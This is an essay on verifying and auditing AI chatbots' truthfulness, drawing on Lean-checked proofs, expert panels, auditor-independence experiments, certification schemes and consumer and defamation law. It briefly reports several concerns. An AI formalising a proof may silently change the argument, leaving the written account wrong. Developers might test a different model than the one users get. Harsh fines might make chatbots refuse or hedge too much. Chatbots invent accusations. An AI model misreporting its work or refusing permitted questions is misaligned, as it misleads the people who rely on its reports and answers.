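A paper and its Lean code can also cover different things. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which had Lean code, by Xena's count. In about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

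The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how a careful check works. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* puts it in words: every zero of the function, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof written with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

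1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own computers without errors.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

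The last check guards against a fault in the kernel, such as the one Lean's developers had to fix earlier in 2026. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker completed this check on the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

The statement was easy to trust because experts had vetted it before anyone had a proof to promote. Other results lack this advantage. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which another AI company proved in 2026, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones.

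Even when a theorem is stated correctly and its Lean proof is valid, the written explanation may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a flawed argument into Lean can repair it or take another route without saying so, which would leave the error in the published version. A truthfulness standard could therefore rely on a Lean certificate for the theorem stated in a chatbot's answer, but not for the paragraphs explaining it.

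In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. Most people who use any certificate are also trusting an authority. But anyone who doubts Lean's result can repeat the check with a large enough computer, which nobody can do with a referee's private opinion.

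### The panel on lattice cryptography

A bank needs experts to interpret a theorem about an attack on encryption before it can decide whether to change its software. In November 2026, experts had to do so quickly.

On 30 November, Anthropic published results about lattice cryptography that its Claude models had found. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and several of the new American standards for resisting quantum computers use it. The main result was a quantum algorithm for attacking some of these problems. Its running time grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than anyone had thought possible.

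The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers serving in a personal capacity, issued its assessment the same day. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) had reported a day earlier that the group formed amid online rumours that AI had broken encryption. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that, against the standards in use, the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of those standards.

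An attack can be faster in theory but slower in practice because the theory describes what happens as a problem grows. Suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2 to the power of 10 × (log₂ n)². When n is 4,096, the new attack takes 2¹⁴⁴⁰ steps and the old one takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. When n is 256, the new attack takes 2⁶⁴⁰ steps and the old one takes only 2²⁵⁶. These formulas are invented, but the real standards do keep n at 256 and add security in another way.

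CIRG limited its verdict to the present. It expected the attack to improve soon and did not know whether improvements would threaten the standards. It still advised organisations to continue moving to the new cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the old kind with far fewer resources. A chatbot could summarise this for a bank by saying that the attack is real, that it does not currently threaten the standards, and that experts expect it to improve.

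A day later, Ryan (2026) also concluded, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December the American standards agency, NIST (2026), announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST was judging its own work, and its short statement gave no cost estimate, so CIRG's assessment is more useful evidence.

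Several panel members had more time than the dates suggest, because Anthropic had shared the results with them on 16 November, giving them two weeks. They used AI models to improve the attack and estimate its cost. The panel also had to rely on Anthropic's statement that it had found no better attacks with ordinary computers, since no panel can verify an unsuccessful search from its result alone. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they try, which systems resist, and how much effort they spend on each.

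In the same week, on 2 December, American officials announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objected that the government would not identify the weak systems and that the experts who could explain the problem were staying quiet. Secrecy may protect people until they can replace those systems, but it also prevents the public from examining the reasons for the officials' judgement.

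Expert review can also miss a weakness for years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. According to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the announcement, though they had known about the attack since June.

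### How a conference changed its rules

Panels like CIRG can give one important result their full attention, but conferences have to judge hundreds of papers, and AI has made papers much easier to write. STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules. It also warned of authors who could not explain their own results.

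STOC's 2027 *Call for Papers* limits each author to five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, which makes it easier to avoid conflicts of interest and lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers must both disclose how they used AI. Every listed author must be human and take responsibility for the work, and the call also asks for a 20- to 30-minute video explaining it.

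The video tests whether an author understands the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear in it and present the work in person, and they allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This rule is sensible for a conference whose purpose includes good talks, but it would be a bad one for an institution that certifies truth, since an author can explain a correct proof badly.

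Even with the limit, STOC lists 1,665 submissions. If three members of the 99-person committee read each paper, each member would have to read about 50 in the three months before decisions are due, so the committee will need outside reviewers or AI. STOC calls the rules experiments, and nobody will know until 2027 how well they worked.

AI makes complaints easier to write, just as it does papers, so an adjudicator of AI statements could also receive too many to review. It could limit how many complaints each person may file, and require a company that defends a technical claim to name an employee who can explain it.

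### Which claims each kind of review can handle

| Form of review | AI claims it suits | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Mathematics, and software with an exact specification | Minutes to days once a formal proof exists, plus time to check the statement |
| Expert panel | Urgent technical claims that need interpretation | Days to weeks, with early access |
| Peer review | New research that a system has written up in full | Weeks to months |
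| Systematic review | Effects of treatments and policies that several studies have tested | About a year |
| Replication and retraction | Findings that people already rely on | Months to years |

A chatbot answers in seconds, so none of these reviews can take place before each answer. But a certifier could build a dated answer key in advance from Cochrane's ratings, panel statements and checked theorems, and mark a chatbot down for claiming more certainty than the key supports. The standard could also require a chatbot to tell the user when a finding is its own and no one has reviewed it.

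## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditors

An auditor with a reliable answer key can measure how often a chatbot is wrong, but may have a reason to report a lower figure. In most industries, the company being assessed chooses and pays its auditor. Under this auditee-pays model, an auditor who reports bad news risks losing the client, while one known for leniency attracts new clients.

An auditor can help a client without lying. Suppose a chatbot passes the test described earlier if no more than 12 of its 1,940 answers are wrong, and the auditor counts 14. If the auditor decides that two of those 14 were answers to ambiguous questions and doesn't count them, the chatbot passes. Each decision may be defensible, but an auditor who wants next year's contract will tend to settle doubtful cases in the client's favour.

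### A trial with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to remove this conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors. The auditors visited three times a year to measure pollution in the air and waste water, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. No audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could ban auditors who filed false reports. But a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

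Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that seemed to need an audit, and placed about half of them, at random, under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
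2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for proper measurements and a small profit. Plants under the old rules paid 24,000 on average.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

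Towards the end of the study, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, and 73% of the readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. The back-checks put only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the back-checks. Under the new rules, this gap shrank to about 5 points.

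In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The difference was therefore not only due to the new rules attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size of the effect depends partly on a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think these readings were genuine, but capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

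The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Better audits probably had most of their effect at these plants because a truthful report there could bring a severe penalty. The board threatened or ordered a shutdown in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

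Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they cannot say how much each rule contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the rules depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can still bribe an auditor whose official fee is generous. If plants can choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks.

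Gujarat adopted only part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that helped fund the trial, reports that random assignment and fixed fees took effect in 2015, after the High Court approved them. Four years later, officials were still reviewing the reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. The trial therefore cannot show how well the system Gujarat adopted works.

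### What carries over to AI

Back-checks should be easier for chatbots than for factories. If the first auditor has saved every answer, a second assessor can regrade a sample without visiting anyone. If the second assessor rechecks a random fifth of all audit reports, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. But regrading cannot reveal that the auditor chose easy questions, so the second assessor should also ask some new ones.

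Accuracy bonuses are riskier. A chimney emits a definite amount of pollution, and two competent engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings. Two people grading a chatbot may both rely on a faulty answer key, and a bonus for agreement would then reward an auditor for repeating its errors. A scheme for AI would also have to reward auditors who find errors in the key.

Random assignment is harder to copy because it needs a supply of competent auditors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can examine the most advanced AI systems. If only three were qualified and one was lenient, random assignment would still send a third of developers to the lenient one. That auditor could no longer win extra business by being lenient, but someone would still have to detect the leniency and act on it. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Where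 auditors must first get to know a client, as in financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year.

Random assignment and a central fund also leave the developer in control of what auditors can see. A developer could give a friendly auditor detailed records and limit a critical one to the public chatbot, so the rules would have to specify what every auditor may see.

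### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors once paid for the ratings, but around 1970 the main agencies began charging borrowers instead. By the 2000s, a bank that packaged home loans into bonds could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the agency that gave the most favourable one. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006.

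Those downgrades do not prove that payment distorted the ratings, because many people with no fees at stake also misjudged the housing market. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that are more informative. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

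In 2008 New York's attorney general agreed with the credit rating agencies that they would charge for their work upfront, so that they earned something even if the bank then hired a competitor. Two years later the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain securities, a system similar to the Gujarat reform. The final law only ordered a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never introduced the system.

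An AI developer could shop for opinions in the same way, by letting several certifiers test a chatbot privately and then applying to the most encouraging one. To prevent this, a scheme could require developers to disclose every certifier that has tested the system, including those they did not hire.

### The board that inspects financial auditors

Before 2002, American accounting firms largely reviewed one another. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to expose. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen more for consulting and other work than for the audit. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed a review by its competitor Deloitte.

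Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of directors, rather than the managers whose accounts they examine, now hires them. The act also restricts the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit. The PCAOB registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can punish them. A levy on public companies and brokers funds the board. Canadian Accountant reports that the levy recently fell by 18.4%, to $306 million.

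The best-known result of an inspection is the share of audits in which the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion. For the four largest firms, known as the Big Four, the combined rates are:

| Year of inspection | Audits with too little evidence |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) breaks down the 2025 results, which the PCAOB published in August 2026. Deloitte and EY each had a rate of 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. The rates were much worse at two smaller firms, BDO (34%) and Grant Thornton (33%). Inspectors found faults in 66% of audits of brokerage firms, according to Bloomberg Tax's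 *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

The PCAOB mostly picks audits that it considers risky, so these are not error rates for all audits. An auditor can also collect too little evidence for accounts that turn out to be correct. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, adds that inspections are not meant as a full assessment of a firm. The rates also cannot show how much the PCAOB improved auditing, because nobody ran comparable inspections before it existed.

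It is also unclear why the Big Four's rate fell so far in 2025. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the inspectors' findings may have become weaker. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The Big Four's latest reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, while the previous year's all had the same date. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the post suggests that the board may have removed some findings after such challenges, though it calls this speculation.

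The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since the post puts the odds of a random drop this large at 1 in 14,000. But the rate was also low in 2020, at 12%. Enforcement weakened in 2025 too. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's financial penalties fell by half, to about $17.6 million. Outsiders cannot determine why the rate fell because the law keeps the draft findings and the firms' challenges secret.

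A supervisor of AI auditors could produce evidence that is easier to interpret. In laboratory proficiency tests, organisers send every laboratory the same sample and compare the results. The supervisor could similarly give every auditor the same chatbot, altered to answer 3% of a set of questions wrongly, and publish each auditor's estimate of the error rate. If the estimates improved from year to year, outsiders could check that the test had not become easier.

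### Notified bodies and the PIP breast implants

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies assess some products before companies can sell them. National governments approve these bodies, but manufacturers choose and pay them. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system. PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

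TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, as the EU's Court of Justice recounted in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). TÜV Rheinland announced every visit, never examined PIP's business records and never had the implants tested. PIP hid the industrial silicone before inspections. By the time French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

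The court held that EU law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to take further steps only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. But PIP's purchase records might have provided that evidence by showing that it bought much less medical gel than its implants needed. EU rules now require notified bodies to make surprise visits to makers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years.

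For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to PIP's purchase records would be server logs showing which model and hidden instructions were used to answer real users. An auditor could compare that model and those instructions with the version the developer supplied for testing.

The AI Act also uses notified bodies, but only for some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside assessment. Providers will assess most other high-risk systems themselves.

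### From auditor to accreditor to government

Someone also has to check the organisations that issue certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI, shows how this usually works:

1. A company sets up procedures for managing its AI systems and hires a certification body to audit them.
2. The certification body follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42006, which dates from 2025 and adds requirements for AI. These include what the auditors must know and how much time they must spend.
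3. An accreditor, such as UKAS in Britain, reviews the certification body's files and watches its auditors at work.
4. A government recognises the accreditor. Each EU country may have only one national accreditor, and accreditors from other countries evaluate it.

Having a single accreditor prevents certification bodies from shopping for an easy one. But companies still pay certification bodies, which pay accreditors. ISO/IEC 42006 makes auditors more competent and consistent but doesn't change who hires them. Certification bodies can also sell certificates without being accredited, so customers have to check for accreditation.

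An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, not the accuracy of its AI. A company could set a target of answering 90% of voting questions correctly, measure its chatbot's performance every month and keep careful records. It might qualify for the certificate even if the chatbot got one in ten of those questions wrong. Customers would still need a test of the chatbot itself to learn how accurate it is.

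### Auditing the most advanced AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of companies whose AI systems are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would check the companies' safety and security claims and compare their practices with the law, industry practice and their own policies. Auditors would examine the whole company, including AI systems it uses only internally.

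The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and look at risks across the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

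Higher levels require evidence such as a model's internal workings, training methods, records of decisions and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. At present, companies usually negotiate access case by case and can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

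An auditor would also list the conditions under which a finding holds, and the finding would lapse automatically when one of them changed. For a voting chatbot, the conditions might include the model version, the search tool and the date of the answer key. If Arizona moved its primary, as it did in 2026, the finding on Arizona would lapse until someone tested the chatbot again. Automated monitoring could make such retests frequent, while auditors could review less often the matters that change more slowly, such as how the company makes decisions.

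Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors' independence through standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between AI companies and auditors. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that such a body would also need protection against sudden cuts and the replacement of its entire board.

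Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, and two work for a company that insures them, so some of their employers could gain from a larger market for audits. Accuracy is a small part of the proposal. Brundage and colleagues list false medical information among the failures that developers need to prevent, and an auditor could check a company's published error rate. But the proposal sets no limit on false statements, and a developer that published no accuracy figures would give auditors fewer claims to check.

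In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish an audit, which looks for failures in a finished system, from assurance, which also examines how people build and run the system and helps them improve it. Their method should cover both process and results, include everyone from managers to the people affected, give assessors clear instructions, recommend specific improvements and have evidence that it works. It consists of a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions, a scoring guide and a report template.

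The researchers tried the method on two systems, one that labels business documents for a large company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing. They also interviewed six experts. The early results were positive, but the researchers carried out both trials themselves, and neither system was a general chatbot. The method could examine accuracy, but it is not a truthfulness standard. It also does not solve the payment problem, because the researchers define third-party assessors as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, and such people could still depend on the company for their income.

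### Independent verification organisations

Some American states are starting to recognise AI assessors by law. California's Governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, for instance over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report.

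The law does not require developers to hire an IVO. A developer that hires one may pay it market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a fee for passing, but an IVO can still hope for repeat business. In Gujarat, that hope gave auditors one reason to file false reports.

Developers gain only a limited legal benefit from an audit that followed the state's standards. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider the audit but is not bound by it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill went much further. If an approved body had certified a system, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. That would have given developers strong reasons to seek certificates and to look for a lenient certifier.

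The Governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits the law covers. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client during an audit. Earlier versions would also have banned them from accepting one for 12 months afterward, which is closer to the waiting period that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

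Other states have taken smaller steps. Fathom (2026), an organisation that campaigns for IVOs, reports that Virginia enacted a law in April ordering a study of the idea, and that Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme.

California's two laws contain no truthfulness test. An IVO could choose to measure how often a chatbot gives false answers, but it could also gain its designation for expertise in another risk, such as cyberattacks. A voter who sees that an IVO has assessed a chatbot would still need to find out which risks the IVO covered.

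### AIUC-1 and the insurers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched in 2025, combines a certificate with insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a business, such as handling refunds. It deals with truthfulness more directly than the other schemes because it calls for safeguards against invented facts and outside tests of those safeguards. But it does not set one maximum error rate for all certified systems.

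AIUC earns more if more companies buy certificates and insurance, which gives it a reason to keep the standard's requirements easy enough to attract customers. Insurance also creates pressure for stricter requirements, because whoever pays the claims loses money when a certified system makes expensive mistakes. That pressure is weaker if AIUC passes most of the losses on to other insurers.

An insurer also cares only about errors that lead to claims. If a $20,000 test would reduce expected claims over refunds by $50,000, the insurer should pay for it. If the same test would instead prevent 1,000 voters from seeing a wrong deadline, but none of them would be likely to win compensation, the insurer has no financial reason to run it. Insurance could therefore help make business chatbots more accurate while doing little for election information.

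### Who should pay

The payment models have different weaknesses:

| Who pays | Example | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company under assessment | Rating agencies, notified bodies, California's IVOs | Auditors compete to please their clients |
| Companies jointly, through a levy | The PCAOB's inspections | Companies may lobby for a smaller levy, and politicians can cut it or replace the people who spend it |
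| An insurer | Insurance linked to AIUC-1 | The insurer ignores harm that nobody can claim for, and may charge more for a risky system instead of rejecting it |
| The government | Pollution inspections by Gujarat's board | Staff may be too few, budgets depend on politics, and officials may favour statements that suit the government |

Who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. Since 2015, plants in Gujarat have paid a fixed fee for their audits, but software picks the auditor. An AI scheme could work similarly by charging each developer according to its number of users and assigning it an auditor for three years. The developer would still pay, but could not offer the auditor another contract in return for a good report.

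A levy also works best with some protection from the people who control it. Lawmakers could set it for several years at a time and stagger board members' terms. They could also require the supervisor to publish any finding it changes after a company objects, along with the reason for the change. If the PCAOB had followed that rule, outsiders could have checked whether challenges from the Big Four helped bring their rate down to 8%.

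## Penalties and remedies: consumer law, courts and data protection

An auditor can establish that a chatbot breaks the standard, but someone else has to make the company fix it. Existing law gives regulators, courts and injured people some power to do this, although legislators wrote most of it with human speakers in mind.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a company saves $2 million by not fixing a fault in its chatbot, and an enforcer has a 5% chance of catching it. A fine of $30 million would cost the company $1.5 million on average, so it would still gain by leaving the fault alone. To deter it, the fine has to exceed the saving divided by the chance of getting caught:

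$2 million ÷ 0.05 = $40 million

If regular testing raised that chance to 50%, a fine of just over $4 million would be enough. Better testing can therefore replace very large fines, which have drawbacks. A start-up worth $10 million cannot pay $40 million, so a fine of that size deters it no more than one of $10 million. A developer that could lose $40 million over an honest mistake may also make its chatbot refuse or hedge on every risky subject. An enforcer can limit this caution by reserving the largest fines for companies that knew about a fault and ignored it.

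Among sanctions other than fines, an order to correct the fault stops the harm but deters little by itself. If such an order is the worst the company risks, ignoring the fault costs it 5% of $2 million, or $100,000, on average. Losing a certificate can cost it much more, provided customers insist on one. Customers can also cancel contracts without waiting for a court, and a large customer can require accuracy in its contracts, as American federal purchasing rules now do. Damages compensate victims and add to the company's costs, but only if the victims find out and sue.

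### Advertised accuracy

A regulator can check a company's advertised claims about its product's accuracy. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can act if a claim is misleading, or if the company had too little evidence when it made the claim. It does not have to find an injured customer or prove intent to deceive.

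Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it was just 53% accurate on general-purpose text. According to the complaint, the tool's model had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing material.

The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) sets out the terms of the company's settlement, most of which last 20 years. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its detection products without competent and reliable evidence, and must post a description of that evidence within a day of making a claim. It also had to email customers about the settlement. The settlement includes no fine, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each later violation of the order.

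State attorneys general enforce similar laws. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general called "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Under the five-year settlement, if Pieces uses such figures in marketing, it must either explain how it defines and calculates them or have an independent auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

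A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident of it, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries without one severe error, by the same arithmetic that gave 299 answers for a 1% limit. Pieces used an AI system to look for severe errors in random summaries and send suspicious ones to a doctor, so the doctor would not see errors that the AI missed.

Pieces also pointed out that the industry had no common standard for classifying such errors. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) similarly notes that the FTC is still working out what evidence a company needs for claims about AI performance. A truthfulness standard could fill this gap by specifying the test. The FTC could then act against a developer that advertised a certificate it did not hold, so even an optional scheme would be enforceable without a new law.

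A company can avoid this kind of enforcement by making no promises. Texas investigated Pieces, which had published an error rate, but it would have had no figure to dispute if a competitor with worse software had published none. Unless the law also requires developers to publish error rates, enforcement against inaccurate figures may lead some developers to stop publishing them.

### Advice to customers

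A business is usually responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline did not give that discount after travel. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that Air Canada argued the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it in February 2024.

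Moffatt won a claim for negligent misrepresentation against Air Canada. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had been careless, and that he had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the airline's website. It asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Evans and colleagues propose asking instead whether other chatbots would have avoided the mistake.

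The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. That compensated him but would not deter a large company. If the chatbot had misled 1,000 customers to the same extent and ten of them had sued, Air Canada would have kept roughly C$644,000 of the C$651,000 it owed them, before legal costs.

A regulator can act for all of a business's customers at once. On 18 November 2026, New Zealand's Commerce Commission published guidance on how existing law applies to AI. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) reports the Commission's view that a business may be responsible if its chatbot misleads consumers, even if the business bought the chatbot from another company. The Commission added that AI output alone is not necessarily evidence that a claim is true. It recommends testing chatbots regularly and keeping records that support claims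 to customers.

A court can fine a business up to NZ$600,000 for each breach of the Fair Trading Act. In August 2026 a court ordered The TV Shop to pay NZ$1.1 million for conduct that included positive reviews by staff who hid their connection to the company. Human employees wrote those reviews, so the case does not show how a court would treat a chatbot's unplanned error.

### Defamation in American courts

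Defamation law protects people and companies from false statements that damage their reputations. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) wrote that under Delaware law a plaintiff must show that the defendant published a defamatory statement about the plaintiff to a third party who would understand its defamatory meaning, and that the statement caused injury. For some especially serious accusations, the plaintiff need not prove a particular loss.

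Public figures anywhere in the United States must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A plaintiff suing a company must trace that state of mind to the people responsible for the publication, which is difficult when no employee chose or even saw the words.

OpenAI won an early defamation case partly on these grounds. The journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains that in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason, of a Georgia court, ruled for OpenAI without a trial for three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters could not prove fault, and he could not recover damages. On the first reason, Loeb &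 Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) stresses that OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes and that Riehl admitted he had not believed the answer.

The ruling on fault matters most for a truthfulness standard. According to Gibson Dunn, the firm that represented OpenAI, Walters could not prove even negligence, because OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors and took great care to warn users about the rest. Under the rule against negligent falsehoods, a company's general efforts would not determine whether a particular falsehood was negligent. AI systems of the day may well have been able to recognise that the accusation was likely to be false, since the text of the lawsuit did not mention Walters.

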